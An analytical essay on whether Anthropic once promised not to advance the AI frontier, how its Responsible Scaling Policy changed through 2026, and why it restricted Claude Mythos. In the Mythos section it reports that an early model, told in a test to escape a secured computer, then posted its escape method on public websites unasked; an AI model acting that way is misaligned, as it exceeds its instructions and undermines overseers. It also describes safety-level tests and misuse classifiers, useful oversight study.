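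Moskovitz's account comes closest to showing that Anthropic made a promise. A chief executive who tells an investor what his company will not do should expect the investor to take it into account. But the case depends on Amodei having used words like "we commit to" or "we will not", and only the two of them know whether he did. The case would also be weaker if they spoke after Moskovitz had invested, because the assurance couldn't have influenced his decision to invest.

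Gwern remembered a much clearer rule, but he may have heard a description of the company's plans rather than a promise. A shopkeeper who tells a visitor that the shop closes at six hasn't promised never to change his hours. One forum participant suggested a useful category between an intention and a promise, in which a company follows a policy until it changes its mind and commits to telling everyone when it does. Gwern's account fits the first half of that description, but no one reports that Amodei committed to announcing a change.

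Under a stricter test, almost nothing would count as a promise. Another participant in the discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* advised treating any laboratory's commitment as a plan that the laboratory will drop if keeping it becomes hard or costly, unless someone could sue the company or a regulator could fine it. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to trust a company, but a poor way to judge its behaviour afterwards, because people can break a promise even if no court would enforce it.

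Even a chief executive's private promise has limited force, because colleagues who never hear of it can't keep it. Hubinger apparently had not heard of this one. One critic said they would have been much less unhappy if Anthropic had told people not to treat any verbal assurance, even from Amodei, as binding unless it was also written on the company's website.

Anthropic has since become more careful about the distinction. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that the 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy lists the company's unilateral commitments separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will only "strive to advance". The earlier version presented some of those recommendations as commitments. Readers of the new policy can at least see which statements are meant as commitments, whereas Moskovitz and Gwern had to work that out from a conversation.

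The alleged promise is also so vague that it is hard to show Anthropic broke it. One critic proposed judging by the company's marketing. If Anthropic advertises a model as the smartest on the market, the critic argued, it is claiming to have done what it said it wouldn't do. Another participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* was reluctant to treat advertisements as the company's considered view, because every company exaggerates. The critic replied that nobody could hold an organisation to anything if its public statements didn't count as evidence. The critic is right about holding a company responsible for what it says, but the size of an advance depends on the model itself, however the company advertises it.

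### Competing explanations

At least five explanations fit the basic facts. Amodei's listeners may have read too much into what he said, or he may have been unclear. He may have meant what he said and later changed his mind. He may also have been deliberately ambiguous, or he may have lied.

Hubinger's explanation puts much of the responsibility on the listeners and those who repeated what they heard. Amodei's public remarks in 2022 were hedged, and people who fear an AI race are eager to hear that one company won't join it. One forum participant argued that members of this community tend to hear ordinary statements of intent as solemn promises.

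Some people also didn't believe Anthropic would have made such a promise. One participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* argued that almost no commercial organisation with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep such a commitment for long. But companies do make promises that they later find too expensive to keep, and this one would have looked much easier to keep in 2022, before ChatGPT's release made clear how much money was at stake.

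Agreement between the witnesses proves less than it seems to, because people who heard nothing remarkable had no reason to come forward. Suppose that Amodei discussed strategy with 20 people, and that each had a 10% chance of mistaking an intention for a promise. The chance that at least two of them did so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 61%.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the listeners' mistakes were independent. But it shows that two people could easily report a promise even if Amodei had never made one.

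However, distortion through retelling can only explain how the belief spread among people who hadn't spoken to Amodei. Moskovitz and Gwern heard him directly. Both remembered a limit on releases, which would be an oddly specific thing to mishear, and employees reportedly confirmed that the company had been trying to do something similar. People may have mistaken an intention for a promise, but over-reading is a poor explanation of where the idea came from.

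Amodei's listeners came away with different versions of roughly the same idea, which is what we would expect if he was unclear. Moskovitz remembered a limit on meaningful advances, Gwern a rule about second-best models, and Hubinger a habit of thinking carefully about releases. The critic who questioned employees at the social event thought even this innocent explanation was fairly bad, because someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology has to take more care than usual not to mislead an important backer.

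The timing fits well with a change of mind. Anthropic's explanation for releasing Claude in March 2023 is close to the rule that Gwern described, but by August Amodei was talking about staying on the frontier. One forum participant, working from public information, guessed that the policy had changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because of ChatGPT. If so, what Amodei told Gwern in October 2022 was true at the time but outdated within months.

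Changing a policy isn't dishonest in itself. If not advancing the frontier was only an intention, Anthropic was free to drop it, though people who had been told about it would reasonably expect to hear of the change. If it was a promise to Moskovitz, Anthropic needed his agreement or a very good reason to break it. One of the most important missing facts is therefore whether Amodei told his early investors about the change. If he emailed them in 2023 to explain the new strategy, much of the complaint would no longer hold.

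Deliberate ambiguity is hard to distinguish from ordinary vagueness because the words might be the same. When pressed, an honest but unclear speaker will usually clarify, while one who benefits from the confusion will repeat the reassurance without being more precise. Notes of follow-up questions from Moskovitz or Singh would be good evidence, as would drafts in which Anthropic removed a clear sentence, or a pattern of telling each audience what it wanted to hear. The pitch deck may be an example of that pattern, but Anthropic probably wrote it months after Amodei's conversation with Gwern, so it could also reflect a change of plan.

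Even if Amodei gave people a false impression, he lied only if he intended, while reassuring them, to release a model that clearly beat everyone else's. The best evidence against this is that when he spoke to Gwern, Anthropic was withholding a chatbot that it could probably have launched first. An internal plan from the same month to launch a record-setting model as soon as possible would be evidence that he did intend it, but nobody has published one.

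People can also mislead themselves. A founder may sincerely believe he will hold back but not have thought about what he will do when that requires sacrifice. One commenter judged that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. This criticism is worth taking seriously because the commenter thinks it was probably good that Anthropic advanced the frontier.

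Amodei probably described a real policy so loosely that some listeners heard a promise, then abandoned the policy after ChatGPT changed the market. The evidence doesn't rule out that he was deliberately ambiguous. Anthropic's internal release plans from 2022 and 2023, and any notes Moskovitz kept, would probably settle most of the question.

### Was Anthropic obliged to correct the impression?

Anthropic could have been at fault even if Amodei never promised anything, because it may have known about a false belief that helped it and failed to correct it. A participant in *Anthropic AI made the right call* distinguished three cases: staff spread the belief themselves, knew about it and let it stand, or didn't know how common it was.

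Ignorance of the rumour is possible for the period before March 2024, since even Hubinger, who was well connected, had barely heard it. It isn't a plausible excuse afterwards, when Anthropic employees were arguing about the promise in public. When Hubinger's team asked forum readers where Anthropic might be making mistakes, one replied that the company should publicly clarify its early commitments on advancing the state of the art.

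A company has no general duty to correct every rumour about itself. The case for a correction is stronger if the company helped to cause the belief, knows about it, gains from it, and could easily correct it, especially if other people are making serious decisions because of it. Suppose a landlord tells a prospective tenant that he has no plans to sell the flat. He means it, but a week before she signs the lease, he decides to sell. He didn't lie, but most people would still say he should have told her he'd changed his mind.

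Anthropic was in a similar position if Amodei's remarks were sincere in 2022. Safety-minded engineers were choosing where to work, and some people outside the company were helping it for free. One forum participant who had apparently shared research ideas with Anthropic said after the Claude 3 launch that they would probably stop for a while. That is only one person, and nobody has measured how much money or talent Anthropic gained from the belief that it would not advance the frontier. Another commenter doubted there was any evidence that Anthropic had cultivated the belief or benefited significantly from it. But the belief was at least useful to a company recruiting from this community.

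Anthropic's defenders had some reasonable replies. One was unsurprised that the company kept quiet, given how aggressively people attacked the information it did release. The same commenter pointed out that almost nobody outside a small community wanted an explanation, and that Anthropic's customers mostly wanted more models. The hostility was real and would have made a correction less pleasant, but it doesn't affect whether the company owed one. The community's size also matters less than who was in it, since it included early investors and many potential employees.

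The writer of *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests, considered Anthropic the best frontier laboratory on safety. The writer asked the company to confirm, if true, that the Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced its old policy against public launches that meaningfully advanced the frontier, and otherwise to explain what its policy was. The writer had sent most of the list to Hatfield-Dodds two weeks earlier.

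Hatfield-Dodds replied at length but did not address that request. He explained that staff have to avoid revealing confidential information, that he often runs comments past several colleagues, and that people treat any slip as a lie. He also said that even worthwhile communication adds work for teams that are already very busy. These reasons explain why an individual employee might stay out of the argument. They are less convincing as reasons for the company's silence, because a company can state its own release policy without revealing how it trains its models, and Anthropic had reportedly been willing to answer almost the same question in private.

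Anthropic can explain a reversal in public, as Kaplan did when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. Its public page about its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, would be a natural place for a sentence about the frontier.

Anthropic should have clarified its position by spring 2024, whether or not Amodei had ever made a promise. A correction then would have lost the company some goodwill and perhaps a few recruits. That is a reason to think it mattered, since the people with the best claim to the truth are those who would have acted differently had they known it.

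## What does the Responsible Scaling Policy say about advancing the frontier?

Some Anthropic staff thought the company had already made its position on the frontier clear when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to stop scaling if its safeguards fell behind its models, but didn't promise to stay behind its rivals or announce that it was willing to pass them. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to stop with narrower promises that depend on what its competitors are doing.

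### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) designed the policy to prevent AI models from directly causing catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are based on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs.

| Level | Models | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously harmless, such as a chess program | None |
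| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2) | Basic security, usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously | Security that criminal hackers are unlikely to beat, and red-teaming by world-class experts |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this level before training ASL-3 models | Not yet defined |

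The Responsible Scaling Policy separated the danger of using a model from the danger of having one, since someone could steal it. It therefore required Anthropic to put some safeguards in place before training a model and others before releasing it. This was broader than Anthropic's rule for the first Claude, which restricted only releases.

Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic compared new AI models to cars that might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months and each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power.

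The tests were supposed to give a warning early, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of *D*, the warning should come at *D*/6. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches that point and finds nothing. By the next test the model has reached at most

4 × *D*/6 ≈ 0.67*D*,

so Anthropic gets its warning while the model is still a third short of the danger level.

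The draft autonomy test had five sample tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm that spreads between poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks set off the warning.

If that happened before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's security in place. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

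### Danger, not rank

Under the 2023 policy, only a dangerous ability or a missing safeguard could require a pause, regardless of whether Anthropic was ahead of or behind its rivals. Anthropic wrote that its goal was to make the use of more capable models safe, "not to prohibit development" of them.

Suppose that in early 2024 Anthropic trains a model that beats every rival on every public benchmark. Biosecurity experts find that it helps an attacker no more than a search engine and a textbook would. It passes two of the five autonomy tasks, or 40%, which is below the trigger. If Anthropic has its ASL-2 safeguards in place, it can release the model immediately and start training a bigger one, however far ahead of its rivals the model is.

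If the model passes three of the five tasks, Anthropic must stop training it until the ASL-3 security is ready, even if customers can already buy rival models that beat it on every benchmark.

The most capable model is usually the one most likely to have a dangerous ability, so a company in the lead will tend to reach each threshold first and have to put the safeguards in place first. The policy could therefore slow a leader down, unless it had prepared its safeguards in time.

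In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that when judging how much risk a model added, it would ignore the risks from other companies' models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If a rival released a catastrophically dangerous model, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to do the same. Six months earlier, Anthropic had justified releasing Claude by pointing to the progress of other public models. The two positions are compatible, because nobody thought the first Claude could cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic treated competitors' models as a reason to release only in the earlier one.

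### Did the policy announce a change of stance?

The policy became part of the argument over Claude 3 in March 2024, when critics cited Amodei's alleged private promise to hold back. Hubinger replied that Anthropic's strategy had become less vague since the RSP. He said the company would write commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then scale and deploy within them. Another participant read the policy as saying that Anthropic was fine with pushing the frontier as long as its safety procedures kept up. One reader concluded that they themselves should have read the RSP more carefully.

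A critic had read the policy the opposite way. Because they already believed Anthropic had committed to holding back, they took the policy to mean that it would scale responsibly "to the extent that we scale at all", while remaining at or behind the frontier. In hindsight, they accepted that the wording was consistent with leading, but thought it was just as consistent with staying behind. If Anthropic had changed its stance, they wanted it to explain the old position, the new one and the reasons for the change.

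The policy's text supports Hubinger's account of what it allowed. Anthropic wrote that the higher safety levels covered systems that "have never been built before", and it planned to define tests for those levels before reaching them. This preparation would be odd if Anthropic intended to let others build all such systems first.

The critic is right that the RSP didn't announce a change in policy. In it, Anthropic didn't mention any earlier release policy or the idea of releasing only second-best models. It gave one reason to pause without claiming that there were no others, and a commitment to pause for that reason doesn't imply a plan to advance the frontier whenever the reason is absent. An investor who remembered a private assurance from Amodei could have read the whole RSP and seen no sign that the assurance had lapsed.

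The RSP may well have replaced an earlier stance inside Anthropic, as Hubinger's account suggests, but Anthropic never told people outside the company, so the policy could not replace that stance for them. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, written three months after the Claude 3 launch, still expressed disappointment that Anthropic had not clarified its commitments.

### Revisions before 2026

Versions 2.0 (2024) and 2.1 (2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the company's main pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". But several smaller changes made a pause less likely, or at least harder to predict.

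In October 2024 Anthropic decided that passing the autonomy test would no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards by itself, but would lead to more tests. The company also dropped the sixfold safety margin because nobody could measure it with confidence. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that its tests in one area were never explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that it completed one round of tests three days late.

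The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development. Anthropic feared that progress might become too fast for it to evaluate the risks. By treating rapid progress itself as a danger, the policy came closer to addressing the worry about racing. But the threshold still depended on what a model could do, so Anthropic could lead the field without crossing it.

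In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below, and recorded the change in the policy's changelog. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused the company of abandoning one of its earliest promises, because it had not defined ASL-4. Hubinger called that false. The policy then in force specified thresholds for ASL-4, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against them. A narrower version of the article's criticism still holds, because in 2023 Anthropic had also promised detailed warning-sign tests.

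About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. It argued that the dangers the standard covers were more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from theft. That may be right, but the change shows a weakness in any pause rule that a company writes for itself. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the company can pause, improve them or lower the standard, and lowering the standard is usually the easiest.

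### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the general clause requiring a pause, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported, but put three conditional promises in an appendix.

| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
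| Competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement, and could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

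To count as "highly capable" in AI research, a model had to be able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model could therefore lead every benchmark without triggering any promise to delay. Anthropic did say it would maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

The promises also don't cover a close race in which one competitor has poor safeguards, which is the race that people who worry about the frontier fear most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival can't make a strong case for safety. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because of that rival's weak safety case. Anthropic then hasn't promised to delay, even if it can't show that its own model is safe.

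When Anthropic does lead, its promise lasts only as long as the lead. If it is *L* months ahead, and considers any lead longer than *s* months significant, the longest delay it has promised is about

*L* − *s*.

If Anthropic had a nine-month lead and a lead stopped being "significant" at three months, the delay would be six months. Anthropic didn't define "significant", so outsiders can't calculate the actual length. The median stay at the top of Epoch's index since early 2024 has been about seven weeks, which suggests that this promise will rarely require a long delay unless the gaps between companies grow.

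Unlike the 2023 policy, the 2026 policy therefore takes into account whether Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead, the policy can require it to wait until others catch up. This is closer to Anthropic's explanation for holding back the first Claude than to the original RSP. But Anthropic may still extend its lead as far as it likes if it can make a strong case that its models are safe, so the policy isn't a promise to avoid leading.

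Anthropic also reversed its position on comparing risks. It may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say the other four account for eight of the ten points, but if all five go ahead for that reason, the total stays at ten.

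If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of the benefits, "if any", of "advancing frontier capabilities". Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission, must explicitly approve the report if the argument plays a major role in it. These conditions are the closest the policy comes to addressing the frontier directly. They require Anthropic to explain why advancing the frontier is worthwhile, but not to refrain from advancing it.

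### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem, which GovAI also identifies as the company's main justification. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It said that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Kaplan gave TIME much the same reason, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026).

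Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, emphasized different reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post in which he spoke only for himself. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that the rewrite was motivated mainly by design flaws, not by a recent change in politics or a belief that existing models were very dangerous. He also said he didn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is in tension with the official explanation.

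Karnofsky said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted companies to work harder on safeguards, test practices that governments might later require, and build agreement about the risks. In his view, a commitment could serve these purposes without being unbreakable, as long as missing it would be embarrassing. He thought this had worked for ASL-3, because the policy pushed many teams to make Anthropic's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons.

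Karnofsky thought ASL-4 would be different. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and the old policy seemed to require security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or making an equally large sacrifice. He believed a long pause by Anthropic alone would be a mistake. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away.

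Karnofsky's best argument concerns what he called the "grey zone", where a company can't make a strong case that a risk is either low or high. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping people build certain weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position could not point to a clear danger, and Karnofsky feared that others would think it was raising a false alarm. He still thought that a pause by Anthropic alone might one day be the best way to warn the world, but he didn't want to commit to one in advance.

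This is a serious argument against a fixed trigger, but it also undermines part of Anthropic's original case for building frontier models. In 2023 the company expected that if large models were very dangerous, working with them would produce compelling evidence of the danger. If the evidence stays ambiguous for years, Anthropic may get little of the warning it hoped to pass on.

### The critics' objections

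Karnofsky expected people to be upset, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. But he wrote that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2023 text is narrower. It envisaged loosening the commitments substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. That is far more extreme than ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case public as far as possible.

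Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, with its board's approval and after consulting the trust. But in 2023 it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly changing the tests. Removing the central commitment was a much bigger change than these.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that a company must answer for breaking its promises, even when breaking them is right, and for making promises it was bound to break. He quoted an observation that critics of the change tended to talk about duties while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka thought both sides were right. He considered the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it.

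Habryka's position is the most convincing. METR, which worked with Karnofsky in 2023, suggested then that companies include an exception in case rivals rushed ahead. Anthropic could have made that exception prominent, but it presented its pledge as unilateral and drew the British government's attention to the pause. Unlike Amodei's alleged private promise, the pledge was a written public commitment from the company, specific enough for outsiders to notice when it disappeared. Anthropic did at least withdraw it openly and explain why.

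The reversal was also predictable. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that in February 2024, a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company said voluntary rules would work only until AI got close to human level. After that, the researcher expected competitive pressure to override them.

### Later changes

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the three scenarios. That is much weaker than the 2023 pledge, but it means Anthropic can choose to delay even if the conditions in the appendix aren't met.

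Anthropic also changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when its promises about delay apply. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9²).

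The second test requires progress to accelerate overall. If the field would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace, and AI tools brought it back to normal, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build ever more capable successors. Anthropic concedes that this point has "proven difficult to operationalize".

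Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, whether a rival is close behind, and whether its lead is significant. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, so someone other than management can challenge those judgements.

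## Why did Anthropic limit access to Claude Mythos in 2026?

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos mainly because the model was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the company worried about what attackers would do with it. This was the second time Anthropic had kept its strongest model from the public. It held back the first Claude in 2022 because it worried about how rivals would react to a model ahead of theirs.

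### From the leak to the later versions

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February 2026, the day the rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review beforehand to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. It was Anthropic's first such review.

The public learned of Claude Mythos by accident, after Anthropic left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, which *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March. In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos the most powerful model it had developed and placed it in a new tier above Opus. Anthropic already planned to start with organisations that could use the model to strengthen their own software, so the decision to restrict the launch came before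 the leak.

That launch came on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. It didn't plan to make this version generally available, but it wanted to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

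A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Customers were without Fable 5 for about 18 days.

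Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company.

### How Fable differs from Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Anthropic passes some requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, including some about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks some of these restrictions, and Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the September versions work in much the same way, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

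Anthropic had described the approach in April. It uses classifiers, small programs that monitor the model for signs of misuse, and sorts worrying requests into three groups:

- **Prohibited use:** work that almost never has a harmless purpose, such as writing a computer worm.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that is sometimes legitimate but could do serious damage, such as developing a method of attack.
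- **Dual use:** work that is often harmless, such as looking for weaknesses in code.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored all three groups but blocked none of them, because it had vetted the partners and they needed the model for defence. In any general release, it planned to block the first group, and to block the second in many or most cases.

The timing of Fable 5's launch looks odd at first, because only a week earlier *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the "highly robust safeguards" needed for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic had already told customers in late May to expect the models within weeks, so a sudden breakthrough in early June probably doesn't explain the launch.

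With Fable 5, Anthropic withheld many of the model's cyber skills from everyone. This was probably easier than building safeguards precise enough to let defenders use those skills while stopping attackers. The cruder approach would also block some legitimate security work, but it allowed Anthropic to sell the rest of the model.

### The cybersecurity case

Anthropic wrote that it had restricted Mythos Preview "largely" because of the model's cyber capabilities. Over several weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Both projects' maintainers had fixed the flaws by the time Anthropic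 announced them, which is good outside evidence that the flaws were real.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws, which is more dangerous than only finding them. It gave the model 50 types of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts for each type. Mythos Preview could exploit four of the underlying bugs, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. Almost all of the successful attempts relied on the same two bugs. The test was also easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic had left out several of Firefox's defences.

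Outside testers also tried an early version of Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks. Anthropic doesn't name them in its account of the results, though it had given the model to several outside groups, including government organisations. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, poorly defended networks without human help. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed-off computer for running untrusted programs.

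Some experts thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the company had not compared Mythos Preview with conventional code-checking tools or reported how often it raised false alarms, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that other sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but caused no catastrophe when it launched.

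The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is a fair objection to the more dramatic warnings, but it is a weaker objection to Anthropic's decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, so Anthropic couldn't have known the outcome when it restricted Mythos. The outcome is also consistent with defenders having used the early weeks well. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic said checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck, which is a reason to give defenders time before attackers get similar tools.

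Restricting access was also imperfect protection. Tech Trenches claims that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. Anthropic said so in a footnote, which caused an argument in the discussion of the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. On a pessimistic reading, the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. One participant suggested instead that Anthropic saw a specific threat outside the main risks the policy covers. The list of risks Anthropic assessed under the policy supports this explanation, since it covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

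### Was Mythos too expensive to serve?

R&D World suggested that a shortage of computing power had probably also influenced the decision. Anthropic had written in the leaked draft that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Three days before announcing Project Glasswing, the company stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent programs, which can use far more computing power than a person typing. Its chat service had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of disruption.

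Prices point the same way. Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, after the free credits | $25 | $125 |

Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8. At that price, the public model was 60% cheaper than Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run such models by June, or it may have accepted a smaller margin.

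But a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic restricted access the way it did. A company short of chips could raise its prices or limit each customer's use. Anthropic instead chose partners that maintained important software and required them to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. It also kept restricting Fable 5's cyber skills after putting the model on general sale. Cost probably made a wide release in April less attractive, and perhaps impractical, but fear of misuse explains much more of what Anthropic did.

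### Did waiting cost Anthropic its lead?

On 21 October 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company over a leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February to June. He wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

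Fable 5 came out 105 days after staff began using the early version of Mythos, but Anthropic couldn't have sold that version straight away. The company was still improving the model, and early versions sometimes behaved recklessly. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a secured computer and contact the researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. It is fairer to count from 7 April, when Anthropic had a finished model and had completed its safety assessment, which makes the wait caused by cyber risk about nine weeks.

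Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of the lead. The best model on sale in early April, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scores 158.5, and Fable 5 scores 162.5. If Mythos Preview was as capable as Fable 5, then at the recent pace of 14 points a year Anthropic was ahead by

(162.5 − 158.5) / 14 ≈ 0.29 years,

or about three and a half months. By the time Fable 5 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro had reduced the gap to about three weeks.

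On the same assumption, no rival would have overtaken Mythos until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic would have led for about 21 weeks if it had released the model in April. Instead it led for about 12, so it gave up more than two-fifths of its potential lead. Amodei's description fits these figures well.

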